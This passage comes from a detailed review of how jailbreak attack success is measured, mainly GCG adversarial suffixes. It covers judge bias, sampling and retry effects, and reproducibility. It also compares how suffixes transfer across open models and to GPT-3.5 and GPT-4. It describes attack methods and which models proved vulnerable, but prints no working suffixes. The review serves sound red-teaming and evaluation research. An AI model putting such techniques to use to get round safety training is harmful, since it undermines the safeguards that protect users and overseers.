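A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A willing reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared several automated judges with the median human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase check overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both off by about 0.01. The check also ranked attacks on GPT-3.5 poorly, with a weak to moderate negative correlation with the human ranking (−0.39). Most of the attacks came from social media and earlier papers, so the bias may be smaller for GCG replies.

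The bias arises partly because a jailbreak can make a model willing to answer but worse at answering. To isolate this effect, Souly and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested GCG itself, running it for 250 steps on 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They used three judges. The first looks for refusal phrases, the second is a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and the third is Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

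| Model | Prompt | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Request alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2-7B | With GCG | 34 | 4 | 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | Request alone | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| Vicuna-7B | With GCG | 90 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | Request alone | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | With GCG | 74 | 24 | 28 |

GCG's ΔASR on Vicuna is 60 points when measured by refusal phrases but only 10 when measured by the Qwen3 judge. Ten points is five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. No fixed adjustment converts one judge's scores to another's, since the classifier is much stricter than the Qwen3 judge on Llama 2 and slightly more lenient on Vicuna. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so its figures may not be the correct ones.

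The two scoring methods differed most on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when replies were checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when the Qwen3 judge scored them. Of the 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

*PandaGuard* (2025) also found that the refusal-phrase check consistently gave higher success rates than model judges. Two model judges with identical instructions, one built on Llama 3.3 and the other on Qwen2.5, also differed.

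A stricter judge doesn't lower every attack's success rate by the same amount, so comparisons between attacks can depend on the judge. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) scored 5.27 million replies with two popular classifiers, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT. The gap between the two reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

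Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of two commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As scored by an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of jailbreaks and Claude 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.38).

Different judges sometimes give similar success rates. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports a GCG success rate on Llama-2-7B of 32.7% with the HarmBench classifier and 32.3% with GPT-4, though judges with similar totals can still disagree about individual replies.

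If a judge's error rates are known, the reported rate follows from the true rate α:

reported rate = (1 − m) α + f (1 − α)

where m is the share of real successes it misses and f is the share of failures it wrongly passes. The industry consortium MLCommons published such figures in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. By the formula, a perfectly safe model would then get an unsafe-response rate of 37.9%.

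However, the benchmark's overall rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have produced far fewer false positives there than in the calibration test, perhaps because more of the replies were plain refusals. Error rates measured on one mixture of replies can be badly wrong for another, so a judge needs to be checked on replies to the attack being studied.

Success rates may also be inflated when the attack and the judge reward the same things. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate for a gradient-based attack on 40 open models. The attack picks its target responses with a scorer for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and non-refusal, and a scorer with nearly the same criteria decides whether the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a search guided by a score may find replies that score well without being useful.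 The 100% rate can't be compared with another paper's rate until an independent judge has scored the replies.

### The requests

AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so a sample of its requests is less informative than the same number of distinct requests. Souly and colleagues count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in the released version, so a random sample of 100 would contain four or five on average. Other test sets include requests that models answer without any attack. For example, GPT-4 readily answers a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, so every attack is credited with a success it didn't cause.

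Even a varied sample of requests can be too small to measure a success rate precisely. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they list papers that used as few as 40 requests. Researchers also pick different subsets of the same test set, often without saying how they chose them.

Success rates can also depend on the subject of the request. The MLCommons benchmark applied 11 attacks, none requiring access to a model's weights, to 24 requests in each of 11 categories. Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content.

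### Templates, system prompts and an invisible token

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 HarmBench requests and changed one or two details at a time. In their view, a careful researcher might have used any of these versions.

| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77 |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85 |
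| Meta's | *nanoGCG* default | 16-bit | 78 |
| Meta's | Non-ASCII tokens allowed | 16-bit | 73 |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71 |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47 |

The first five rows are close enough that chance could account for much of the spread, since each rate has a standard error of about four points. The 30-point drop without a system message is much too large to be explained by chance. It is surprising that the rate fell rather than rose, because developers often use system messages to make a model more cautious.

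Omitting a special whitespace token from the target response had almost as large an effect on Llama 2. The model begins every reply with this token, but the tokenizer doesn't add it to the target automatically. Without it, GCG has to make the model skip a token it almost always produces before it can make progress on "Sure". After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 91% of requests with the token and 63% without it.

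This mistake is hard to notice because the software strips the whitespace when it converts tokens to text. The mistake could explain some of the low success rates for Llama 2 in other studies, but nobody has checked which studies contain it.

Beyer and colleagues tested the suffix after every step and counted a request as a success if any version worked, which raised all these rates. That probably also explains part of the difference from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who found that individually optimised suffixes worked hardly better than no suffix on the same Llama 3.1 model.

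### Length and temperature

A judge who sees only the start of a reply may miss a later refusal or assume that useful content follows. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The original paper's example was a truncated reply that seemed to begin giving dangerous instructions, but the full replies Souly and colleagues obtained were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole reply, up to where the model stops by itself, but papers still cut replies off at different lengths.

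Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token. Most jailbreak studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gets the same reply every time. Chat services usually sample at random. A suffix that works under greedy decoding may therefore often fail in normal use, and a model that seems safe in tests may occasionally comply.

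Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on 100 harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct. The average success rate for a single try hardly changed, except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became much more spread out. At low temperatures, a request tends to work either always or never, while at higher ones more requests work some of the time, so retrying helps more.

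### The number of attempts

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and about 60% with 90, even though the prompt is no more effective.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that the measured success rate can rise without any attack when more replies are sampled. They sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the popular software they used. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero by all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% by the refusal-phrase check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. Some of the replies judged successful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

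A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, with independent errors, it will report success on 63% of requests after 100 tries even if every reply is harmless. The 50% could therefore, in principle, consist entirely of errors. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%, which suggests that most of the successes were real, but the check relied on one author's subjective judgement.

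The usual GCG experiment tests only the final suffix, once, while rewording attacks such as PAIR get many tries. Beyer and colleagues recommend distinguishing the two designs and accounting for the judge's false positives when an attack gets many tries. The 91% success rate on Llama 2 comes from a GCG run with up to 250 tries per request, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported.

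Changing the attempts can even reverse the order of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of science fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge gave these rates:

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

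The revised set-up limits both attacks to five replies, but it also cuts the rewriting attack from five starting points to one. Its success rate may have collapsed as much because it had fewer starting points as because it had fewer replies. Neither set-up shows which attack is better in general.

Researchers can report different success rates for the same replies, depending on how they summarise them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) distinguishes a prompt's "strength", its average score over several sampled replies, from its "success", the highest score among them. If one reply in ten is fully harmful and the rest are refusals, the strength is 10% and the success is 100%.

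### The mean or the best run

When researchers repeat the search with new random seeds, the success rate also depends on which run they report. If success rates were normally distributed across runs, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.5. Meade and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for universal suffixes on Llama 2, so reporting the best of three runs would add about 17 points on average.

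Results reported over three seeds may not come from three separate searches. *LatentBreak* reports a standard deviation of zero over three seeds for GCG with the HarmBench classifier. Its test set has 159 requests, so the attack must have succeeded on 52 of them each time. Three separate searches would be very unlikely to produce the same count. The seeds probably changed only a later stage, such as the judging, in which case the standard deviation does not measure how much GCG varies from run to run.

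Reporting only the best configuration can also understate the danger. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for PAIR and for an attack that teaches the model a code, other configurations succeeded on requests where the best one failed. A defender who looks only at the highest rate may block that configuration and leave the model vulnerable to the others on those requests.

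### What happens when researchers match the settings

If differences in set-up cause much of the variation, rerunning an attack under its original conditions should give roughly the original rate. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 attacks. One AI agent turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code line by line. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code. Fang and colleagues then matched each paper's requests, target model, attack settings and judge as closely as they could, using GPT-4o as the judge when the original was unavailable or impractical.

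The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points. Fourteen attacks did better than reported, fourteen did worse and two matched.

The procedure was slightly biased towards high rates. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for faults in the code and tried to fix them, but it did not do this when an attack did too well. Six attacks received this extra check. Without it, the average gap would have been between −1.5 and −2 points, which is still close agreement.

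In a test on five attacks, the agents' versions averaged a 66.5% success rate when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For the most complicated attack, having the code raised the success rate by 49 points. The five attacks were not randomly selected, but the result suggests that papers often leave out details that their success rates depend on.

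None of the 30 attacks is a GCG-type attack, because Fang and colleagues' system can't supply gradients and they left out all white-box attacks. Their results therefore don't show that GCG's published rates would replicate equally well. A matching rate also doesn't show that the original judge was right, since a lenient judge will overcount successes again when it is reused.

MLCommons had less success. Maple and colleagues say they could not reproduce some published rates, although they tried several documented configurations of each attack and kept the ones that worked best. They give four reasons. Papers define success differently, ranging from the model not refusing to its response fully achieving the harmful aim. Papers with similar definitions still use different methods to judge whether an attack succeeded. Newer models may resist attacks that are several years old, and an attack optimised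 on one model may not transfer to others. MLCommons keeps the benchmark's attacks secret to stop developers from training against them, so outsiders can't tell which rates failed to reproduce or by how much.

These two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues kept the original models and judges where possible and mostly reproduced the original success rates. Maple and colleagues replaced both the models and the judges, and could not reproduce some of the rates.

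### One set of replies, six success rates

Suppose a researcher runs GCG on the teapot model with three random seeds, gets suffixes A, B and C, and tries each once on the same ten requests. These are the invented results:

| Request | Suffix A | Suffix B | Suffix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| 2 | Useful | Off-topic | Off-topic |
| 3 | Off-topic | Useful | Refusal |
| 4 | Off-topic | Refusal | Useful |
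| 5 | Off-topic | Off-topic | Off-topic |
| 6 | Useful | Refusal | Refusal |
| 7 | Off-topic | Refusal | Useful |
| 8 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| 9 | Useful | Refusal | Refusal |
| 10 | Refusal | Refusal | Off-topic |

A refusal-phrase check passes both the useful and the off-topic replies, while a stricter judge passes only the useful ones. With three ways of combining the suffixes, that makes six rates:

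| Method of counting | Refusal-phrase check | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three suffixes | 60% | 30% |
| Best suffix | 80% | 40% |
| At least one suffix works | 90% | 70% |

If the model also answers request 1 without a suffix, the mean ΔASR by the stricter judge is 20 points. Using the same 30 replies, one paper could accurately report a success rate of 90% and another a ΔASR of 20 points.

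Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record for jailbreak experiments. Adapted to GCG, and with the points from Beyer and colleagues added, a report needs to state:

- what counts as success, which judge decided it, with what instructions and threshold, and how often the judge was wrong on a hand-checked sample of replies to this attack
- the exact requests, how the researchers chose them, and which ones the search used
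- the model version, number format, chat template and system prompt, and whether the target response lines up with the tokens the model really produces
- the code version, target response, suffix length, shortlist size, candidates per step, number of steps and stopping rule
- the temperature, the length limit and the number of replies per prompt
- whether the rate counts replies or requests, and whether it covers only the final suffix or every suffix along the way
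- how many searches the researchers ran, with the mean and spread as well as the best
- the success rate of the unchanged requests, with the same judge and the same number of tries

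## Do suffixes transfer between open models?

Suffixes usually don't transfer between open models, and whether they do depends far more on the target model than on the source. Some models with strong safety training have resisted nearly every suffix optimised on other models, while others comply with suffixes from almost any source. Suffixes also vary a great deal in how well they transfer, and a search through 50 of them found some that worked well on other models.

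### The original source models, with more targets

Meade and colleagues ran the main study. They optimised suffixes on three sets of source models from the 2023 paper: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and both Vicunas with two sizes of Guanaco. They ran three searches per set and tried the resulting nine suffixes on 13 open models. Six of these were preference-optimised (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). The other seven were only fine-tuned: the two Vicunas, the two Guanacos, Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5.

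Llama Guard judged the replies, and the researchers averaged ΔASR over the three suffixes from each set. They also labelled 256 replies themselves to check the judge. Cohen's kappa for agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

The suffixes transferred to some of the fine-tuned-only models. Suffixes from two of the three source sets transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the two Vicuna-only sets transferred somewhat to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. The suffixes mostly failed on OpenChat-3.5, which is also fine-tuned-only.

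The mean ΔASR was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. In the 2024 preprint, Meade and colleagues reported exactly zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β, the newer version of Starling. They set negative values to zero, so a mean of zero implies that every suffix scored zero. These three models also gave no harmful answers to the requests without a suffix, so none of the 225 attempts on each model (nine suffixes, each tried on 25 requests) produced a harmful reply.

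The many attempts involve only nine suffixes. If every search had the same chance of producing a suffix that transfers, nine failures would be compatible with a chance as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. The result is good evidence that a typical suffix from these sources fails on these targets, but much weaker evidence about whether rare ones transfer.

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 2023 paper. When they repeated the original transfer test, with its longer list of requests and its refusal-phrase judge, they got a similar success rate on MPT-7B-Chat. They saw no transfer to Llama-2-7B, for which the 2023 paper had given no transfer rate. They conclude that the results differ mainly because their study tested more kinds of target model. This seems right, although MPT was the only model in the repeat that had a result in the 2023 paper and wasn't used to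 optimize the suffixes.

They also tested two attacks that work differently from GCG. BEAST builds a suffix with beam search and needs no gradients, while AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by repeatedly altering and selecting them. Prompts that these attacks optimised on Vicuna also transferred inconsistently, and especially poorly to preference-optimised models.

### Suffixes from preference-optimised models

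Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes that can break a well-defended model also break others. They optimised suffixes on each of the six preference-optimised models and on three pairs of them, again with three searches each. None of these nine models or pairs produced suffixes that transferred consistently. No suffix reliably worked on either size of Llama 2 unless the search had used that model.

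Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and suffixes optimised on the 13B model failed on the 7B. The researchers call this remarkable because the two models belong to the same family. The failure from 13B to 7B is less surprising, because only one of the three suffixes optimised on the 13B model had worked even there, and only on a few requests. When the researchers optimised on both sizes together, two of the three suffixes failed on both models.

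A suffix that doesn't break its own source model has little effect to transfer, so much of this experiment measures how hard it is to find a working suffix for these models. A test of transfer alone would start with suffixes that work well on Llama-2-7B and count how many also work on Llama-2-13B.

### Why were fine-tuned-only models easier targets?

In a broader comparison, Meade and colleagues used 21 source sets, which gave 63 suffixes. For each of several targets, they picked the source set that transferred best, leaving out the target itself. Even the best set showed almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B or Starling-7B-β, but transfer to Koala and Saferpaca-7B was high. They regard a ΔASR of about 20 points as substantial for a transferred suffix, because most suffixes achieve no more than 50 points on their own source.

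Saferpaca and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat both started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, so they share an architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data. The researchers built Saferpaca by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples. Both models refuse nearly all harmful requests without a suffix. Averaged over five test sets, Saferpaca gave harmful answers to 2.1% of them and Llama-2-7B-Chat to 0%. Yet transferred suffixes often worked on Saferpaca and almost never on Meta's model. This difference must come from later training, but preference optimisation need not be the cause, because Meta's later training also differed in its data and in how thoroughly people tested the model.

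The system messages could also have affected the comparison. Meade and colleagues gave Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat a long message telling the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT got general messages about being helpful or polite. Four of the six preference-optimised models got the safety message, as did OpenChat, which stood out among the models trained only by fine-tuning for resisting transfer.

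The safety message can't be the whole explanation. Gemma resisted without any system message, and Saferpaca was easy to attack even though its training used the same safety message. But the message might account for the results on Starling and OpenChat, and rerunning those two models without it would be an easy way to check.

### Do the suffixes work on new kinds of request?

On fine-tuned-only models, they generally do. Meade and colleagues took suffixes optimised on 25 AdvBench requests and tried them, on the same model, with 25 other AdvBench requests and four further test sets:

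| Test set | Number of requests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Ten kinds of malicious intent, such as theft and tax fraud |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Hate speech |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Controversial topics such as vaccination and immigration |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Questions from a dataset of human conversations with chatbots |

A suffix that worked on the requests used in the search usually worked on the others too. For all four fine-tuned-only models in the main comparison, ΔASR was higher on the 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. A suffix shouldn't do better on requests it wasn't tuned for, so the new ones were probably easier. The suffixes did about equally well on the first three sets in the table, including the hate-speech requests, which are quite unlike most of AdvBench.

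The suffixes did markedly worse on Q-Harm, but the test set may be responsible. One of the example questions that Meade and colleagues print from it asks which country Dutch people live in, and no suffix can make the answer to that harmful. They also tested a model that had learned very little refusal. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to 76% of AdvBench requests but only 36% of those in Q-Harm. This suggests that a suffix has much less room to raise the rate on Q-Harm than on the other test sets.

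Meade and colleagues caution that the requests in all these sets are similar in length and often in style. A 20-token suffix might have less influence on a request several paragraphs long.

These results concern one model at a time. They suggest that when GCG breaks a fine-tuned-only model, the suffix it finds weakens refusals in general, not just for 25 particular requests.

### The limits of the study, and its change of title

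Searches longer than the 24-hour limit might have found suffixes that transfer. Llama Guard labels a reply as harmful whether or not it answers the request, so some of the successes may be useless to an attacker. The replies were also at most 64 tokens long, which left a model little room to refuse after first agreeing.

The preprint also listed its reliance on a single attack method as a limitation. The journal version adds BEAST and AutoDAN, so it drops that point, but GCG is still the only one of the three that uses gradient-based search.

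The researchers claim that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, and that those it does find don't work consistently across models. They "do not claim non-existence of triggers that transfer" to these models.

The paper was originally titled "Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal", but the journal published it in August 2025 as "Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models". The abstract now describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable" instead of "not universal". The new wording is weaker and fits the evidence better, and the main findings are the same.

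### An early report of weak transfer

Zhang and colleagues had already reported poor transfer in 2023, in a paper mainly about a different attack. They optimised one suffix on the two Vicunas and two Guanacos, then tested it on four models with all 520 AdvBench requests. Of these models, only Vicuna-7B had been used in the optimisation. ChatGLM2-6B came from a different developer, and the other two, Marcoroni-7B and Llama-2-LoRA, scored highly on a public leaderboard for open models.

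For comparison, they also tried a handwritten instruction telling the model to start with "Sure, here is". These are the results in per cent:

| Target | Suffix: no refusal phrase | Suffix: harmful reply | Instruction: harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (also a source) | 73.5 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 62.5 | 21.0 | 54.2 |
| Marcoroni-7B | 95.4 | 49.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama-2-LoRA | 94.8 | 40.6 | 23.7 |

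Zhang and colleagues concluded that GCG is "NOT strongly transferrable" after comparing the 21% to 50% on new models with the 77% on Vicuna. Meade and colleagues would count a gain of 20 points as significant transfer, so the two teams could describe the same numbers differently.

It isn't clear, however, how much of the 21% to 50% success rate is due to the suffix, because the comparison has no success rate for requests without it. The harmfulness judgments are also doubtful, because they came from Marcoroni-7B, one of the models under test, which classified each reply without seeing the request. Checking only for refusal phrases would have shown near-perfect transfer of the same suffix to Marcoroni and Llama-2-LoRA.

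The handwritten instruction beat the suffix on three of the four models, including the one the suffix was optimised on. The comparison used only one suffix, so this could be bad luck, but it shows that an optimised string can transfer and still work less well than a simple handwritten instruction.

### Nineteen models attacking one another

In September 2026, Wertheizer and colleagues published a much larger set of transfer results, collected to test a defence. They optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests on each of 20 source models, then tried the suffixes on other models. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for 11 of their 19 targets with no defence applied. The averages are unweighted and exclude suffixes optimised on the target itself.

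| Target | Own suffixes | Suffixes from other models, average | Lowest and highest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat-7B | 81 | 73 | 60–82 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65 | 56 | 47–67 |
| Starling-7B | 75 | 48 | 34–78 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 77 | 44 | 28–73 |
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 29 | 19–38 |
| Yi-6B | 67 | 14 | 7–28 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17 | 14 | 8–25 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 54 | 4 | 0–12 |
| Gemma-7B | 17 | 2 | 0–4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.3 | 0–1 |
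| Llama-2-7B | 23 | 0.2 | 0–1 |

Transfer success depends far more on the target model than on the source model that supplied the suffix. The average success rate across sources ranges from 0% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to 73% on NeuralChat, while each source's average across targets falls between 18% and 26%.

The highest success rates are probably not evidence of transfer. Suffixes optimized on Llama-3-8B worked on 1% of requests to that model and 73% of requests to NeuralChat. A search that failed on one model is unlikely to have produced an excellent attack on another, so NeuralChat probably refuses so rarely that almost any suffix, or none, would give a similar rate. The matrix has no success rates for requests without a suffix, so it can't show how much the suffixes added.

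Comparing sources for the same target avoids part of this problem, because how often the target answers plain requests doesn't depend on the source. Starling complied with 78% of requests when the suffixes came from OpenChat, about the same as with its own suffixes, but with only 34% to 58% when they came from any other model. The reverse direction looked similar, and OpenChat complied with 73% of requests with Starling's suffixes. Suffixes can evidently transfer very well between some pairs of models, and these two have almost identical internal representations of harmful prompts.

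Qwen shows the opposite pattern. GCG suffixes optimized on Qwen itself worked on 54% of requests, but those from any other model worked on at most 12%. The same is true of Llama-2-7B on a smaller scale, which agrees with what Meade and colleagues found.

The two studies disagree about Starling and OpenChat. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to either, while the matrix shows average success rates of 48% for Starling and 44% for OpenChat. Possible reasons include the safety message that Meade and colleagues gave both models, the use of raw success rates instead of ΔASR, and differences in the judge, the requests and the version of Starling.

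The absolute rates in the matrix may not be reliable, because Wertheizer and colleagues report lower rates for some of the same pairs in a separate evaluation of five of the models they went on to defend. Vicuna's overall rate was 4.8% by the automated judge and 2.9% after they checked the replies by hand. Mistral's rate was about 36% either way, and the rates for the other three models were below 3%. The suffixes may also be weak, since Vicuna's own worked on only 17% of requests. Stronger ones might transfer more often.

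The choice of requests also made a large difference. With HarmBench requests and five source models, transferred suffixes worked on Mistral only 11.8% of the time.

### A transferred suffix as a starting point

A suffix that fails on a new model may still be a useful starting point for attacking it. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe direct transfer as limited, but they started their search on one model with a suffix from another. They optimised the suffix on the first model for only the first token of the target response, such as "Sure", then continued on the second model with the full target.

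With Llama-2-7B as the second model, an ordinary universal search succeeded on 19.5% of new HarmBench requests. Starting from another model's suffix raised this to between 25% and 30%, depending on which model supplied the suffix, with the same total number of steps. Running both stages on Llama 2 gave 39%. A suffix from another model therefore seems to provide some of the benefit of running the first stage on the target itself, though part of the gain may come from splitting the search into two stages. The second stage needs the target model's gradients, so this isn't transfer in the usual sense.

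### The best of 50 suffixes

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, which argues that a suffix can be universal and transferable even when the search used one model and one request. Of 50 GCG suffixes generated on Llama 2, the best worked on 92% of the harmful requests when tried on that model. The set also contained suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral and 56% of requests to Vicuna, though each of the three figures may come from a different suffix.

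The 92% measures universality on the source model, and a best score that high is compatible with a typical score below 40%. In the reproduction by Meade and colleagues, three universal suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 38% on new requests, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If suffix scores followed a normal distribution with those values, the best of 50 would score about 83% on average. The two studies used different searches, so the comparison is only rough.

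The transfer figures are also far higher than an average suffix achieves. In the matrix from Wertheizer and colleagues, suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 34% of requests to Mistral and 8% of requests to Vicuna. Luck in picking the highest of 50 scores probably explains only part of the difference. If all 50 suffixes had a true rate of 34% on Mistral and researchers tested each on 100 requests, the highest score would be about 45%, not 86%. The same calculation for Vicuna gives about 14%, not 56%. Differences between the studies might explain some of the gap, but it seems very likely that some suffixes transfer much better than others.

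*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* goes further and calls GCG suffixes "inherently universal and transferable". The result for the best of 50 suffixes can't support that claim, because it shows only that the search sometimes produces such a suffix and gives little information about the other 49.

### How both findings can be true

"A typical suffix rarely transfers" describes the middle of a distribution, and "some suffix transfers" describes its upper end. Suppose that 1 suffix in 25 works well on a given target and the rest do nothing. The chance that a set of n suffixes includes at least one that works is

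1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

| Suffixes tried | Chance that at least one transfers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 9 | 31% |
| 50 | 87% |

Two teams could accurately report different results for the same method, because a team that tried nine suffixes would probably find no transfer and a team that tried 50 would probably find some. The average success rate over three suffixes would usually be zero, and even if one worked on 60% of requests and the other two on none, the average would be only 20%.

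The two sets of results also concern different targets, so they may not conflict. Meade and colleagues report near-zero averages for Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, while the best-of-50 results are for Vicuna, a fine-tuned-only model, and Mistral, which complied with suffixes from every source in the matrix. A more direct test would be to take 50 suffixes that work on Llama-2-7B and try them all on Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B.

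The relevant number depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker with a single attempt has to rely on a typical suffix, or on one that did well on the source model. If the attacker can try all 50 suffixes on the target and see which replies are useful, they can find the best one and keep using it. They are then no longer relying on transfer alone, because they used the target's replies to choose the suffix. To measure how well the chosen suffix works, researchers would need to pick it using one set of requests and test it on another.

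## Do suffixes transfer to commercial models?

Plain GCG suffixes transferred well to several versions of GPT-3.5, and more than one team has confirmed this. On later versions of GPT-4, and on most closed models released since, the success rate has usually been a few per cent or less. These results are hard to check because a company can change its service without notice. In 2024, the success rate of one set of suffixes on GPT-3.5 fell from nearly half of requests to about one in twenty.

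### Early 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge

In their 2024 preprint, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo that Zou and colleagues had reported, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used the original refusal-phrase check, which is lenient, and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had optimised them on. Both choices favour the attack, so the GPT-4 result is stronger evidence against transfer than it would be in a stricter test. They gave no version number or test date for either model.

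Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, did name the versions. They optimised a separate suffix on Vicuna for each of the benchmark's 100 requests, using the original search settings, and sent the results to two OpenAI models with randomness turned off. Llama-3-70B judged the replies. The suffixes worked on 80% of requests to Vicuna, 47% to GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and 4% to GPT-4-0125-Preview. (The digits give the version's release date as month and day, so these versions date from November 2023 and January 2024.)

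On GPT-3.5, the suffixes worked on 50% of the requests taken from AdvBench and 47% of those written for the new benchmark, so the transfer doesn't seem to have depended on AdvBench's repetitive wording.

The 4% success rate on GPT-4 may not reflect any real transfer. When Chao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it had wrongly counted 11.6% of harmless replies as successes, so all four successes could be errors. GPT-4 might also have answered those four requests without a suffix, and there is no baseline for plain requests to rule this out.

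GPT-4 was still vulnerable to other attacks. The rewording attack PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests to the same version, and an attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix succeeded on 78%. Both attacks could query GPT-4 repeatedly and adapt to its replies, whereas the GCG suffixes were used unchanged.

### The fall from 47% to 5%

After Chao and colleagues released their suffixes, the success rate on OpenAI's models dropped to about 5% in tests dated 5 June 2024. They thought safety patches were the likely reason. The drop must have been almost entirely on GPT-3.5, which had started at 47%, because GPT-4 had started at 4%. With 100 requests, the standard error of the 47% figure is about 5 points, so chance can't explain a drop this large.

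OpenAI had the opportunity to respond to these strings, because the researchers had shared them with leading AI companies before publication and then posted them in a public repository to make the benchmark reproducible. OpenAI could have blocked the strings, trained a model to refuse them, or made its service more resistant to unreadable suffixes in general. Testing the same strings again can't distinguish between these explanations. That would take new, unpublished suffixes, optimised on Vicuna in the same way and tested on the same day as the old ones.

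Chao and colleagues don't say which version they retested in June. A dated version is supposed to stay the same, so if they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 again, a filter outside the model would be a likelier cause than retraining.

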